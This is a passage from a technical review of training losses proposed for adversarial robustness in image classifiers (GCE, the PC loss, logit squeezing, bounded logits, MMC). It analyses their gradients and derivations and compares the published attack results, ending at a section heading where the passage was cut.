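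The gradient suggests a reason. A false class's share q_j doesn't depend on the true class's logit, so changing that logit affects only the guiding factor. The gradient of the loss with respect to the true logit is therefore −α · f_y^α · (1 − f_y), multiplied by the normalised entropy. For an image with f_y = 0.001 and evenly split false classes, its magnitude is 0.016 at α = 1/2, 0.033 at 1/3 and 0.050 at 1/5. Larger exponents thus give smaller gradients on the images that most need correcting, and a task with many classes probably has more such images.

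### The Probabilistically Compact loss

Li and colleagues' loss compares the true class with each false class in turn:

L_PC = Σ max(0, f_j + ξ − f_y), summed over the false classes and averaged over all images

This is a hinge loss. A false class adds nothing to the loss if its probability is at least ξ below the true class's. Otherwise it adds ξ minus the gap between the two probabilities. With ξ = 0.3 and a true-class probability of 0.5, a false class at 0.1 adds nothing and one at 0.4 adds 0.2.

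The loss sums over all the false classes, although it was motivated by the most probable one. Li and colleagues give two reasons. The most probable false classes change during training, so a fixed list would not work. Also, once a highly ranked false class meets the margin, every class ranked below it does too, so the less probable classes should drop out of the loss automatically.

For a false class that breaks the margin, they give the gradient with respect to the true class's logit z_y as:

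∂(f_j + ξ − f_y) / ∂z_y = −f_y · (1 − f_y + f_j)

The gradient is negative, so training raises the true logit. For a given f_y, it is larger when the false class is more probable.

Li and colleagues set the margin ξ to 0.995 and train the network in two stages. They use cross-entropy for T epochs (passes through the training images), then the PC loss with the logit constraint for another T. T is 50 for MNIST and two similar sets of small greyscale images, and 150 for colour images. Their baseline trains with cross-entropy for all 2T epochs, so both methods get the same number of passes.

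Calling the PC loss a "drop-in replacement" for cross-entropy is generous. As tested, training uses cross-entropy for the first half and then switches to the PC loss. The user also has to choose the margin, the weight of the logit constraint and when to switch, though these demands are small compared with those of adversarial training.

### A margin of 0.995 hardly singles out the runner-up

With a margin this large, the less probable classes almost never drop out. Li and colleagues do not spell this out, but it follows from their formula. A false class escapes the penalty only if f_y is at least f_j + ξ. Since f_j cannot be negative, no false class escapes while f_y is below ξ. All K − 1 terms are then positive, and the "max" has no effect. The false probabilities add up to 1 − f_y, so the loss for the image is:

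(1 − f_y) + (K − 1)ξ − (K − 1)f_y = 1 + (K − 1)ξ − K · f_y

When the true class's probability is below 0.995, the PC loss depends only on that probability, not on the individual false-class probabilities. Cross-entropy has the same property, which these designs were meant to correct.

Take two sets of probabilities for three classes, with the true class first. The values below use α = 1/3 for GCE.

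| Loss | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| PC loss, ξ = 0.995 | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| PC loss, ξ = 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| GCE | −0.573 | −0.794 |

The probability gap is 0.1 in the first set and 0.25 in the second, so a loss that rewards wide gaps should be lower for the second. GCE is lower for the second set, and so is the PC loss with a margin of 0.3, which penalises only the 0.4 class in the first set and adds 0.05 for each false class in the second. At the published margin, the PC loss is the same for both sets, as is cross-entropy.

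Each entry below is the negative gradient of the loss with respect to a logit in the first set, so training raises the logit when the entry is positive.

| Loss | True class (0.5) | Runner-up (0.4) | Third class (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | +0.50 | −0.40 | −0.10 |
| PC loss, ξ = 0.995 | +0.75 | −0.60 | −0.15 |
| PC loss, ξ = 0.3 | +0.45 | −0.44 | −0.01 |
| GCE | +0.10 | −0.33 | +0.23 |

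With ξ = 0.3, almost all the downward push falls on the runner-up. GCE lowers the runner-up and raises the third class, because it is designed to make the two equal. With ξ = 0.995, every push is exactly 1.5 times as large as with cross-entropy.

Below the margin, the gradient of the PC loss for any image is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by K · f_y. The two losses push the network in the same direction for any one image and differ only in how much weight they give that image relative to others. The PC loss therefore puts no more emphasis on the runner-up class than cross-entropy does.

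With the published margin, the loss can penalise some false classes more than others, as Li and colleagues describe, only when f_y is between 0.995 and 0.9975, a range of a quarter of a percentage point. At f_y = 0.997, for example, a false class at 0.0025 adds a small penalty and one at 0.0005 adds none. Once f_y reaches 0.9975, no false class can have a probability above 0.0025, so the loss is zero.

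A smaller margin has its own drawback. For the loss to separate a strong rival from a weak one at f_y = 0.5, ξ must be below 0.5, but training then stops widening the gap once the true class leads every false class by ξ. With one fixed margin, the loss therefore either treats the false classes alike through most of training or produces only a modest gap.

Li and colleagues do report that the PC loss widens the average probability gap on test images. For ResNet-56, the gap rose from 0.527 with cross-entropy to 0.558 with the PC loss on CIFAR-100, and from 0.131 to 0.231 on Tiny ImageNet. They take this as evidence that the loss directly enlarges the gap. The reduced formula suggests that the loss instead raises the average by changing which images training focuses on.

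Suppose a ten-class network can give the true classes of two images probabilities of either 0.9 and 0.01 or 0.5 and 0.3. The PC loss is lower for the first outcome (5.41 against 5.96) because the average true-class probability is higher. Cross-entropy is much lower for the second (0.95 against 2.36) because −log 0.01 is very large. Below its margin, the PC loss can therefore fall when the network becomes more confident on images it can get right, even if it almost certainly fails on others. That could easily raise the average gap between the true class and the runner-up without any special treatment of the runner-up.

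Li and colleagues also argue that their loss suits datasets with many classes better than GCE does, because the true class's probability, f_y, tends to be lower there and flattening the other classes' probabilities can widen the gap only so far. The argument has some merit, since the gap for a given f_y is widest when the other classes share the remaining probability equally. Widening it further requires raising f_y, but cross-entropy also does only that.

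### Why badly misclassified images barely train

Adding up Li and colleagues' gradient over all K − 1 false classes gives the total gradient on the true logit while f_y is below the margin:

PC loss: −K · f_y · (1 − f_y)

Cross-entropy: −(1 − f_y)

For ten classes, the sizes compare as follows.

| True-class probability | Cross-entropy | PC loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.099 |
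| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 2.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.900 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.099 |

Cross-entropy gives the most weight to the images that the network gets most wrong. The PC loss gives the most weight to images whose true class has a probability of 0.5, and it gives an image at 0.01 no more weight than one at 0.99. An image at 0.5 has about 25 times the weight of an image at 0.01 under the PC loss, but half the weight under cross-entropy. These relative weights matter more than the absolute sizes because Li and colleagues train with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts its steps to the recent size of the gradients.

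The cause is the softmax function, which is nearly flat when a class's probability is close to zero. Raising the true logit slightly then hardly changes f_y, and the PC loss measures only f_y. Cross-entropy takes the logarithm, whose slope of 1/f_y cancels the flatness.

An untrained network spreads its probability roughly evenly, so with ten classes the true-class probability f_y starts near 0.1, where the PC loss and cross-entropy have equally strong gradients. Later in training, learning from some images can lower f_y on others. The PC loss is poor at correcting this because its gradient weakens as f_y falls.

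Researchers have already met this problem with mean absolute error, the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct ones. Mean absolute error equals 2 · (1 − f_y), and the reduced PC loss is K · (1 − f_y) apart from a small constant, so the two rank a network's predictions in the same way below the margin. Mean absolute error is popular in work on mislabelled data, because a loss that gives little weight to badly misclassified images also gives little weight to many images with wrong labels. But networks trained with it often learn hard tasks poorly. *Evaluating the Impact of Loss Function Variation in Deep Learning for Classification* (2022) found that it performed best of the losses tested on MNIST, while on CIFAR-10 the networks trained with it predicted only one class and scored 10%. The paper suggests that the loss's poor gradients may be the cause.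 However, squared error failed in the same way on CIFAR-10, so the training set-up may also be partly responsible.

Papers disagree about why mean absolute error underfits. The size of its gradient is proportional to f_y · (1 − f_y) and peaks when f_y is 0.5, which contradicts the common explanation that it lacks cross-entropy's 1/f_y term and so treats all images equally. *IMAE for Noise-Robust Learning* (2019) makes this unequal treatment its main point, but argues that the weights still vary too little between images to tell correctly labelled ones from incorrectly labelled ones. If the probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the variance of the weights would be 0.09 for mean absolute error and 0.33 for cross-entropy. *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023) replies that mean absolute error underfits even when all the labels are correct, so label noise cannot fully explain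 the underfitting.

The cross-entropy warm-up avoids much of the problem. By the time Li and colleagues switch losses, the network should already classify most training images correctly, which places them in the range where the PC loss has a useful gradient. Images whose true-class probability is above 0.9975 no longer contribute to the loss, and any that the warm-up left near zero will probably stay there, so the rest of the training acts mainly on the images in between. Leaving an image near zero does little harm if it is mislabelled or hopelessly ambiguous, but it wastes a useful example if the image is merely difficult.

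The weakness is milder in GCE when the false classes are evenly split. At α = 1/3, an image with a true-class probability of 0.5 has less than twice the weight of one with a probability of 0.01, which helps explain why Chen, Liang and colleagues can train with GCE from the beginning. The weakness is severe when the network is confidently wrong. For probabilities of 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01, with the true class first, the complement entropy is close to zero and the gradient on the true logit has a magnitude of about 0.006, compared with 0.99 under cross-entropy. Networks are rarely that confident early in training, so they may seldom get stuck.

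### Accuracy on clean images

Despite these gradients, the PC loss with its warm-up reduces accuracy only slightly on most of the datasets Li and colleagues tried. The figures below are percentages of clean test images classified correctly.

| Dataset | Cross-entropy | PC loss with logit constraint |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) | 95.5 | 95.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 90.1 | 90.2 |
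| CIFAR-10 | 91.6 | 91.2 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 94.9 | 94.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 38.2 | 37.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40.2 | 67.7 |

The first six rows support the claim of comparable accuracy, with no difference larger than half a point. The last row shows a gain of 27.5 points on clean images, which is implausible for a loss that points in the same direction as cross-entropy for almost every image, especially when half of the network's training had already used cross-entropy. Chen, Liang and colleagues' cross-entropy baseline on CIFAR-100, with a different network, reached 68.1%. Li and colleagues' baseline most likely trained badly on this dataset, which also makes it a poor basis for comparing robustness there.

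The designers promise both clean accuracy and robustness, and clean accuracy is the easier of the two to keep. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) tested another margin-based loss without adversarial training and kept 87.35% clean accuracy on one network, but accuracy under AutoAttack was still only 0.13% with a heavier weight on the margin term.

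## The view that keeping logits small makes a classifier robust

COT, GCE and the PC loss are designed to widen the gap between the true class and the other classes. Some researchers instead try to keep the logits small, or at least finite, which usually narrows the logit gap. In their full method, Li and colleagues attempt both by combining the PC loss with a logit constraint.

### Cross-entropy has no finite optimum

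An ordinary label is one-hot, with a target probability of 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. Softmax can output exactly 1 only if the true class's logit exceeds all the others by an infinite amount. In *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness*, Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2020) state the theorem that if a network can produce any logits for each training image, at least one logit is infinite at the minimum of cross-entropy. With two classes, a logit gap of 5 leaves a loss of 0.0067 and a gap of 10 leaves 0.000045, so training can always lower the loss a little by pushing the logits further apart.

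The ideal network therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant. Two training images with different labels would have infinitely different logits, although no pixel can differ by more than 1. Kanai and colleagues concede that this doesn't immediately make the network vulnerable, because the gap that an attacker has to close is infinite too. But they worry that training fixes the outputs only at the training images, and it is hard to predict how such a steep function behaves near them. In real networks, the logits also stay far from infinite, because standard techniques such as weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and early stopping limit their growth.

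The other motive is an observation reported in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues, 2019). Networks adversarially trained on strong attacks had smaller logits than those trained on weak attacks, which had smaller logits than those trained on clean images. A loss that forces logits down might therefore produce robustness without the computation needed to generate adversarial examples. But small logits might only be a side effect of whatever makes those networks robust.

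### Label smoothing and logit squeezing

Label smoothing replaces the one-hot target with a less certain one. Shafahi and colleagues use this version, with K classes and a smoothing parameter α between 0 and 1:

target for the true class = 1 − α + α/K

target for each false class = α/K

Cross-entropy then reaches its minimum when the network's probabilities equal these targets, so the best logit gap is the logarithm of the ratio between them. For ten classes this gives:

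| α | Target for the true class | Best logit gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | infinite |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 3.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 2.40 |
| 0.95 | 0.145 | 0.42 |

The last row is a plausible case, since several of the best networks in their experiments used α = 0.95. Label smoothing determines the gaps between logits but not their absolute values, because adding 100 to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the loss.

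Logit squeezing, which Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow introduced in 2018, penalises the logits directly. Kanai and colleagues write the loss for one image as:

L = cross-entropy + (λ/2) · (z₁² + … + z_K²)

At the minimum, the true class's logit equals (1 − f_y)/λ and each false class's logit equals −f_j/λ, so no logit's magnitude can exceed 1/λ. With ten classes, the logit gap is about 3.8 and the true-class probability is 0.83 when λ is 0.05. When λ is 0.5, the gap is about 1.5 and the probability is only 0.33. Shafahi and colleagues penalise the length, not the squared length, of the logit vector for a whole batch of images, so their penalty weight, β, is not comparable with λ.

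### A smaller gap helps only if the gradients shrink faster

To see what small logits could achieve, Shafahi and colleagues estimate the smallest change per pixel that moves an image from its true class y to a false class j:

ε ≈ (z_y − z_j) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_j‖₁

This ratio is DeepFool's distance estimate for a per-pixel budget, and Shafahi and colleagues call its denominator the gradient gap. Training can raise the ratio by widening the logit gap, making the gradients smaller, or aligning the gradients so that any change to the image that lowers the true class's logit also lowers the false class's.

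In Shafahi and colleagues' measurements on MNIST and CIFAR-10, adversarial training narrowed the logit gap but shrank the gradient gap far more. If the logit gap falls from 10 to 2 and the gradient gap from 1,000 to 50, for instance, the estimated perturbation rises from 0.01 to 0.04. They attribute the narrower logit gap to the training loss. A network makes more mistakes on attacked images, and cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so the loss is lowest when the network is less confident.

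The formula's accuracy depends on the attack and the budget. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, it predicted that 55.0% of images would survive a budget of 8/255, and about 56% survived one-step FGSM. But the formula assumes FGSM, and only 46–47% survived 20-step PGD. For an adversarially trained MNIST network with a budget of 0.3, it predicted 56.7%, but about 95% survived. A linear approximation is less reliable over such a large change.

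Shafahi and colleagues then tested whether shrinking the logits or the logit gap would also shrink the gradients. On its own, this did not shrink them enough to make the networks robust. Label smoothing reduced the gradient gap on MNIST, but the logit gap collapsed as well, and the networks became slightly less robust. Every MNIST network they trained with label smoothing or logit squeezing alone had 0% accuracy under 40-step PGD.

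Shafahi and colleagues got different results when they also added random Gaussian noise to the training images. In one set of MNIST runs, noise alone gave about 12% accuracy under PGD, label smoothing alone gave 0%, and the two together gave 77%, compared with 93% for adversarial training. They suggest that the penalties flatten the network's outputs only at the training images, and that noise extends the flattening to the images around them. Adding noise takes little compute because it doesn't require running an attack during training, but a loss function that depends on noise is not a complete defence by itself.

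On CIFAR-10, a network trained with strong logit squeezing and noise kept 52.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 45.8% for an adversarially trained network, and it was also more accurate on clean images. With 1,000 steps, its accuracy fell to 40.9%. Shafahi and colleagues describe the drop as slight, though they acknowledge that their network is less robust than the adversarially trained one against attacks this strong. A loss of 11 points means that the 20-step attack stopped too early to measure this network's robustness properly. Mosbach and colleagues had already argued in 2018 that logit squeezing seems to mask gradients.

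### The bounded logit function

A penalty only discourages large logits. Kanai and colleagues instead make them impossible by putting a bounded function g between the network's last layer and the softmax. The logit for a class is γ · g(u), where γ is a fixed scale and u is the last layer's raw output for that class, which they call a pre-logit.

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is a natural way to bound the logits because its output always lies between −1 and 1, but it doesn't bound its inputs, the pre-logits. Because tanh is always increasing, training can always lower cross-entropy by raising the true class's pre-logit and lowering the others, so the best pre-logits are infinite even though the logits are not. The class with the largest pre-logit also has the largest logit, so removing tanh after training would leave every decision the same, even though the network's scores would then have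 no bound.

Their alternative, the bounded logit function (BLF), rises to a peak and then falls:

g(u) = 2 · [u · σ(u) + σ(u) − u · σ(u)²] − 1, where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u))

Near zero, the function is much like tanh. It peaks at about 1.2 when u is about 2.4, then falls back towards 1, and it is symmetric about the origin. Cross-entropy therefore has a finite optimum, where the true class's pre-logit is 2.4 and every other is −2.4, giving a logit gap of 2.4γ. With ten classes and γ = 1, the true class's probability at this optimum is only 0.55. In the trained networks, the largest pre-logits averaged about 2.4 whatever the value of γ, close to the prediction.

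#### The evidence on logit size

Kanai and colleagues chose this design after measuring how robustness varies with the size of the logits. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different strengths of label smoothing, logit squeezing and tanh, then attacked each one with 100-step PGD at a budget of 4/255. Robust accuracy was close to zero when the average norm of the logits exceeded about seven. Networks with tanh could be vulnerable even with small logits if their pre-logits were large.

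A threshold of seven cannot hold for all networks, because dividing any network's logits by ten after training would bring their norm below seven without moving a decision boundary. The tanh networks are an example, since their logits are bounded but their pre-logits are large. At most, the norm indicates how training has shaped the rest of the network.

Kanai and colleagues looked for such an effect in the network's convolution layers, which apply small filters across the image. They averaged the layers' operator norms, which limit how much each layer can amplify a change in its input. The average was 19.6 for the ordinary network and 11.2 with BLF. When γ was also trained, it grew large, the average rose to 20.1, and the gain in robustness disappeared. So the bound on the logits made the layers less sensitive, as long as training could not loosen it. However, multiplying the layers' norms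 gives only an upper limit on the whole network's sensitivity, and the true value may be much lower.

#### Results without adversarial training

The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for networks trained only on clean images. The perturbation budgets are 8/255 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 0.15 for a seven-layer network on MNIST. AutoPGD is the self-tuning version of PGD used in AutoAttack. Here it is run either untargeted, with cross-entropy as the loss, or targeted, with the ratio of logit differences as the loss.

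| Data and attack | Cross-entropy | Logit squeezing | Label smoothing | BLF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SPSA | 0.3 | 23.5 | 24.9 | 23.4 |
| CIFAR-10, Square Attack | 0.3 | 20.1 | 27.6 | 31.7 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted AutoPGD | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted AutoPGD | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MNIST, SPSA | 51.3 | 69.2 | 73.8 | 82.4 |
| MNIST, Square Attack | 35.6 | 46.2 | 51.5 | 56.1 |
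| MNIST, untargeted AutoPGD | 31.6 | 41.8 | 48.5 | 75.8 |
| MNIST, targeted AutoPGD | 27.7 | 39.8 | 37.9 | 38.6 |

On CIFAR-10, the targeted attack found an adversarial example for essentially every image. The higher figures in the other rows therefore measure how hard those examples are to find, and some attackers may fail to find them. On MNIST, part of the gain remained under the targeted attack, but BLF no longer had a large lead over the other two methods.

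Even these figures somewhat overstate robustness, because Kanai and colleagues chose the best of several parameter settings separately for each attack. The numbers in one column can therefore come from different networks, but a defender has to choose one network before the attack.

They also checked whether BLF misleads attacks because it falls beyond its peak. They replaced BLF with tanh in a trained network, computed PGD examples on the altered network and tried them on the original. On networks trained without adversarial examples, these attacks did better than direct ones only at budgets above about 10/255. The falling part of the curve therefore doesn't explain why PGD does poorly at smaller budgets, where the table shows that a better attack succeeds too.

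Kanai and colleagues accept that none of the three methods is robust enough against strong attacks without adversarial training, and they leave open why small logits help. They see BLF as mainly useful when added to adversarial training.

### The logit constraint in the PC loss

Li and colleagues give a different reason for keeping logits small. They expect the PC loss to widen the probability gap and the logit constraint to make that gap hard to cross.

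Write m(x) for the logit gap on image x. Li and colleagues start from the difference between the logarithms of the two classes' probabilities, which equals m(x) because the softmax denominators cancel. For a small change δ to the image:

m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + δ · ∇m(x)

The network makes an error when the left side is negative. If δ may have length τ, the worst δ points against the gradient and lowers the gap by τ · ‖∇m(x)‖. A defender should therefore make ‖∇m(x)‖ small. So far the argument is consistent with DeepFool's formula, which has the same quantity in its denominator.

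Li and colleagues do not penalise this gradient directly. They approximate it by how far the gap falls under the worst change δ̂:

‖∇m(x)‖ ≈ [m(x) − m(x + δ̂)] / τ

They then reason that in a robust model the attack reduces the gap but leaves it positive, so that 0 < m(x + δ̂) < m(x). The fall in the gap is then less than the whole gap, which gives:

‖∇m(x)‖ < m(x) / τ

If the right-hand side is below a constant C, the gradient must be too. They therefore minimise the PC loss subject to m(x) < C′, where C′ = τC.

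#### The derivation assumes a robust model

The inequality 0 < m(x + δ̂) means that the attack has failed, so the derivation assumes the robustness that the constraint is supposed to provide. Suppose the logit gap is 2 on a clean image and the worst permitted change lowers it to −8. The gap falls by 10, so the gradient is about 10/τ, five times the supposed limit of 2/τ. This image would satisfy a constraint of m(x) < 3, but the network would still misclassify it under attack.

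The last inequality can also be written as τ · ‖∇m(x)‖ < m(x), which is the condition for surviving the attack. If the gradient stays the same, shrinking the gap m(x) makes this condition harder to meet. For example, if the gap falls from 2 to 1, the attacker needs half the perturbation.

The constraint could still help if it led training to shrink the gradient more than the gap, as adversarial training does. Only experiments can show whether the gradient shrinks enough, and Shafahi and colleagues found that it did not when they narrowed the gap with label smoothing alone. The constraint also makes it harder for training to lower the PC loss just by scaling up the logits. Li and colleagues test the PC loss and the constraint together, so their results don't show what the constraint contributes.

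#### The threshold has no effect on training

To enforce the constraint, Li and colleagues add it to the loss with a multiplier λ:

L = L_PC + λ · average of [max(0, m(x)) − C′]

In the standard method for constrained problems, the multiplier λ grows during training while the network violates the constraint and falls to zero when there is slack. Their formula instead minimises over λ, which would push the multiplier down exactly when the average gap is too large. They avoid this in their experiments by fixing λ at 0.05.

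With λ fixed, λC′ is a constant, and subtracting a constant from a loss doesn't change its gradient, so training is the same for every value of C′. The remaining term penalizes each correctly classified image by 0.05 times its logit gap, even when the gap is already far below C′. Misclassified images have a negative gap and incur no penalty.

#### Where the two parts cancel

The PC loss and the penalty pull against each other. Li and colleagues do not calculate where they balance, but their formulas determine it. With two classes and a logit gap of m, the probability gap is tanh(m/2), so below the margin ξ the loss is:

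L = ξ − tanh(m/2) + 0.05 · m, apart from a constant

As the logit gap m widens, the PC loss falls at a rate of ½ · (1 − tanh²(m/2)) and the penalty rises at a rate of 0.05. The two rates are equal when tanh²(m/2) is 0.9, which gives a logit gap of about 3.64 and a probability gap of about 0.95. The published margin of 0.995 would require a logit gap of about 5.99. In the two-class case, the penalty therefore stops the network from reaching the margin, even if the network can produce any logits.

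With more classes, the balance moves closer to the margin, because the PC loss has a term for each false class and its pull grows in proportion to their number. For ten classes, the same calculation gives a logit gap of about 5.3 and a probability gap of about 0.99. The penalty is therefore weak on most images and matters mainly where the true class's probability is near or above 0.995. There it limits confidence, much as mild label smoothing does. The cross-entropy warm-up probably leaves many training images with wider gaps than this, so part of the second stage of training may just narrow them.

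The penalty depends on the difference between the true class's logit and the runner-up's, so the network can reduce it by raising the runner-up's logit. In an example with three classes, the probabilities are 0.99 for the true class, 0.006 for the runner-up and 0.004 for the third class. The entries below are negative gradients, so training raises a logit when its entry is positive.

| | True class (0.99) | Runner-up (0.006) | Third class (0.004) |
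|---|---|---|---|
| PC loss | +0.030 | −0.018 | −0.012 |
| Penalty | −0.050 | +0.050 | 0 |
| Total | −0.020 | +0.032 | −0.012 |

On this image, the full method lowers the true class, raises the runner-up and pushes the third class further down. It therefore narrows the gap between the true class and the runner-up, which the PC loss was designed to widen.

### Fixed centres for the features

The Max-Mahalanobis center (MMC) loss addresses the unchecked growth of outputs by leaving softmax out of training. In *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) object that softmax depends only on differences between logits, so cross-entropy doesn't directly control where an image's features lie. Training can keep pushing features outwards for slightly lower losses, which leaves them thinly spread. Pang and colleagues think this hurts robustness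 because earlier research found that robust classifiers need much more training data than ordinary ones. If the data is limited, they argue, a loss should at least pack the features of each class densely together.

Their loss gives every class a fixed target point. With h for an image's feature vector and μ_y for the centre of its true class:

L_MMC = ½ · ‖h − μ_y‖²

The loss is zero when the features are at the centre, so it does not push them beyond it. The centres come from *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks* (2018), which analyses how to space the class centres to increase the average distance from an image to a decision boundary. All the centres have the same length, 10 in the main experiments, and their directions maximise the smallest angle between any two. For ten classes, each pair of centres is about 96° and 14.9 units apart.

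MMC fixes the centres before training, which avoids a problem with an older method, the center loss. The center loss learns the centres along with the features, so when used alone it can reach zero by shrinking them all to the same point. Researchers therefore have to combine it with cross-entropy.

MMC keeps its outputs finite but not small. If each class's score is minus half the squared distance to its centre, as in the 2018 method, then with ten classes an image whose features lie exactly on its class centre has a logit gap of about 111. By Kanai and colleagues' rule of thumb, such a network should have almost no robustness. A gap this wide also makes the cross-entropy gradient vanish, so a fair test needed a different attack objective. Pang and colleagues used adaptive attacks on the MMC loss itself.

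They report these accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent, for a ResNet-32 under untargeted PGD with a budget of 8/255:

| Training | Clean images | 10-step PGD | 50-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 92.9 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Same centres, with softmax (2018 method) | 92.4 | 16.5 | 9.7 |
| MMC, random centres | 92.3 | 29.2 | 18.4 |
| MMC, optimal centres | 92.7 | 36.0 | 24.8 |
| Adversarial training, cross-entropy | 80.9 | 55.4 | 53.9 |

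The comparison with the 2018 method supports their case against softmax, because both methods use the same centres and MMC kept 15 points more accuracy under the 50-step attack. Placing the centres carefully mattered less, since random directions gave 18.4% accuracy and achieved about 70% of MMC's improvement over cross-entropy.

The claimed robustness depends heavily on the strength of the attack. Going from 10 to 50 steps lowered accuracy by 11 points for MMC and by less than two for adversarial training. Pang and colleagues say that accuracy levelled off at 100 and 200 steps. Accuracy also fell as they strengthened the gradient-free SPSA attack. The untargeted version left 57.0% accuracy with 128 random patterns per gradient estimate, 41.0% with 4,096 and 37.0% with 8,192. They take the approach towards the 36.0% left by 10-step PGD as evidence that MMC doesn't mask gradients. The gradient-free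 attack did no better than the white-box one, which is reassuring, but accuracy was still falling at the largest number of patterns they tried.

Dense features, clustered tightly around their centres, don't guarantee robustness, because the attacker changes pixels, and a small change to the image may still move its features from one centre to another, 14.9 units away. Like the logit constraint, the MMC loss sets the distances between a network's outputs but not how sensitive the network is to its input, which depends on training.

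## What these losses achieved against standard attacks

Chen, Liang and colleagues and Li and colleagues tested their losses on networks trained only on clean images, using FGSM, BIM, PGD, MIM and the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack. In each group's tests, its loss beat cross-entropy under every attack and budget. The gains ranged from a fraction of a point to more than 50 points, depending on the attack, the network and the quality of the baseline.

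### Settings and main figures

Both groups ran BIM for 10 steps, and PGD and MIM for 40 steps. Their perturbation budgets ranged from 0.1 to 0.3 on greyscale images and from 0.04 to 0.2 on CIFAR-10. A budget of 0.04 is about 10/255, slightly above the common 8/255. For CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, Li and colleagues lowered the budget to between 0.005 and 0.015 and ran the attacks for only 10 steps because, they said, the data are more complex.

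Both groups used LeNet-5, a small early convolutional network, on MNIST, but their networks for CIFAR-10 also differed. Chen, Liang and colleagues used ResNet-56, which has 56 layers and shortcuts that carry a block's input past the block. Li and colleagues mainly used VGG-13, a plain sequence of 13 layers, and used ResNet-56 for a direct comparison with GCE.

Each entry below gives the percentage accuracy with cross-entropy, then with the new loss. "PC" means the PC loss with the logit constraint. GCE uses α = 1/3.

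| Loss | Data and network | Budget | Clean | FGSM | PGD | MIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCE | MNIST, LeNet-5 | 0.3 | 99.2 → 99.3 | 15.0 → 47.2 | 0.0 → 2.2 | 0.0 → 38.8 |
| GCE | CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 0.04 | 92.0 → 92.8 | 14.8 → 41.2 | 0.0 → 5.9 | 0.0 → 15.4 |
| GCE | CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 0.04 | 68.1 → 68.3 | – | 0.0 → 2.9 | – |
| GCE | Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.04 | 60.5 → 61.4 | – | 0.0 → 9.5 | – |
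| PC | MNIST, LeNet-5 | 0.3 | 99.2 → 99.2 | 31.8 → 65.0 | 0.8 → 39.7 | 1.5 → 43.3 |
| PC | CIFAR-10, VGG-13 | 0.04 | 91.6 → 91.2 | 4.3 → 53.1 | 0.0 → 27.6 | 0.0 → 34.3 |
| PC | CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 0.04 | – | 12.7 → 58.4 | 0.0 → 10.2 | 0.0 → 16.0 |
| PC | CIFAR-100, VGG-13 | 0.015 | 40.2 → 67.7 | – | 0.4 → 52.6 | 0.3 → 48.9 |
| PC | Tiny ImageNet, VGG-13 | 0.015 | 38.2 → 37.7 | – | 0.8 → 15.8 | 0.6 → 14.6 |

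For GCE on Tiny ImageNet, the paper's text names ResNet-50, but the caption of the robustness results names ResNet-56.

An attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, so the lowest figure in each row matters most. At a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, the GCE network kept 38.8% accuracy under MIM but only 2.2% under PGD, so its robust accuracy is at most 2.2%. On CIFAR-10, the GCE network kept 5.9% under PGD, which is better than cross-entropy's 0% but far too low for a working defence.

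GCE improves on COT, the two-objective method it was developed from. On CIFAR-10 at 0.04, accuracy under BIM was 7.5% with COT and 19.6% with GCE. Under MIM, it was 0.0% with COT and 15.4% with GCE.

The PC loss has larger gains, but they vary across datasets even with the same network. With LeNet-5 and a budget of 0.3, accuracy under PGD was 39.7% on MNIST, 33.2% on KMNIST and only 4.6% on Fashion-MNIST. With VGG-13 and a budget of 0.04, it was 27.6% on SVHN, the same as on CIFAR-10.

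### The PC loss against GCE

Li and colleagues compared the PC and GCE losses on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using the network types and attack settings from the GCE paper. The PC loss did better in 22 of 26 settings. The difference was often large on MNIST. Under PGD at a budget of 0.2, the PC network kept 50.2% accuracy and the GCE network 9.6%.

On CIFAR-10, the PC loss and GCE are much closer. The PC loss leads by 17 points under FGSM at 0.04 (58.4% against 41.2%), but no other difference exceeds five points. The PC loss also leads under PGD at 0.04 (10.2% against 5.9%) and under CW (3.3% against 0.8%). GCE leads under BIM at 0.04 (19.6% against 16.6%) and by 1.5 points under MIM at each of the two larger budgets.

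The comparison isn't fully controlled, because Li and colleagues copied the GCE figures from the earlier paper but trained and attacked the other networks themselves. LeNet-5 trained with cross-entropy, the baseline in both papers, kept 15.0% accuracy under FGSM at 0.3 on MNIST in one and 31.8% in the other, although the network, loss and attack were nominally the same. A difference of that size between GCE and the PC loss under FGSM could therefore come from the set-up. The set-up is less likely to explain the 40-point lead under PGD, since the baselines for that test were 1.6% and 3.3%.

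Neither paper reports how much its robustness figures vary between training runs. Most of the differences between losses on CIFAR-10 are a few points, so a second run of each could change which one scores best.

### Why VGG-13 and ResNet-56 give such different scores

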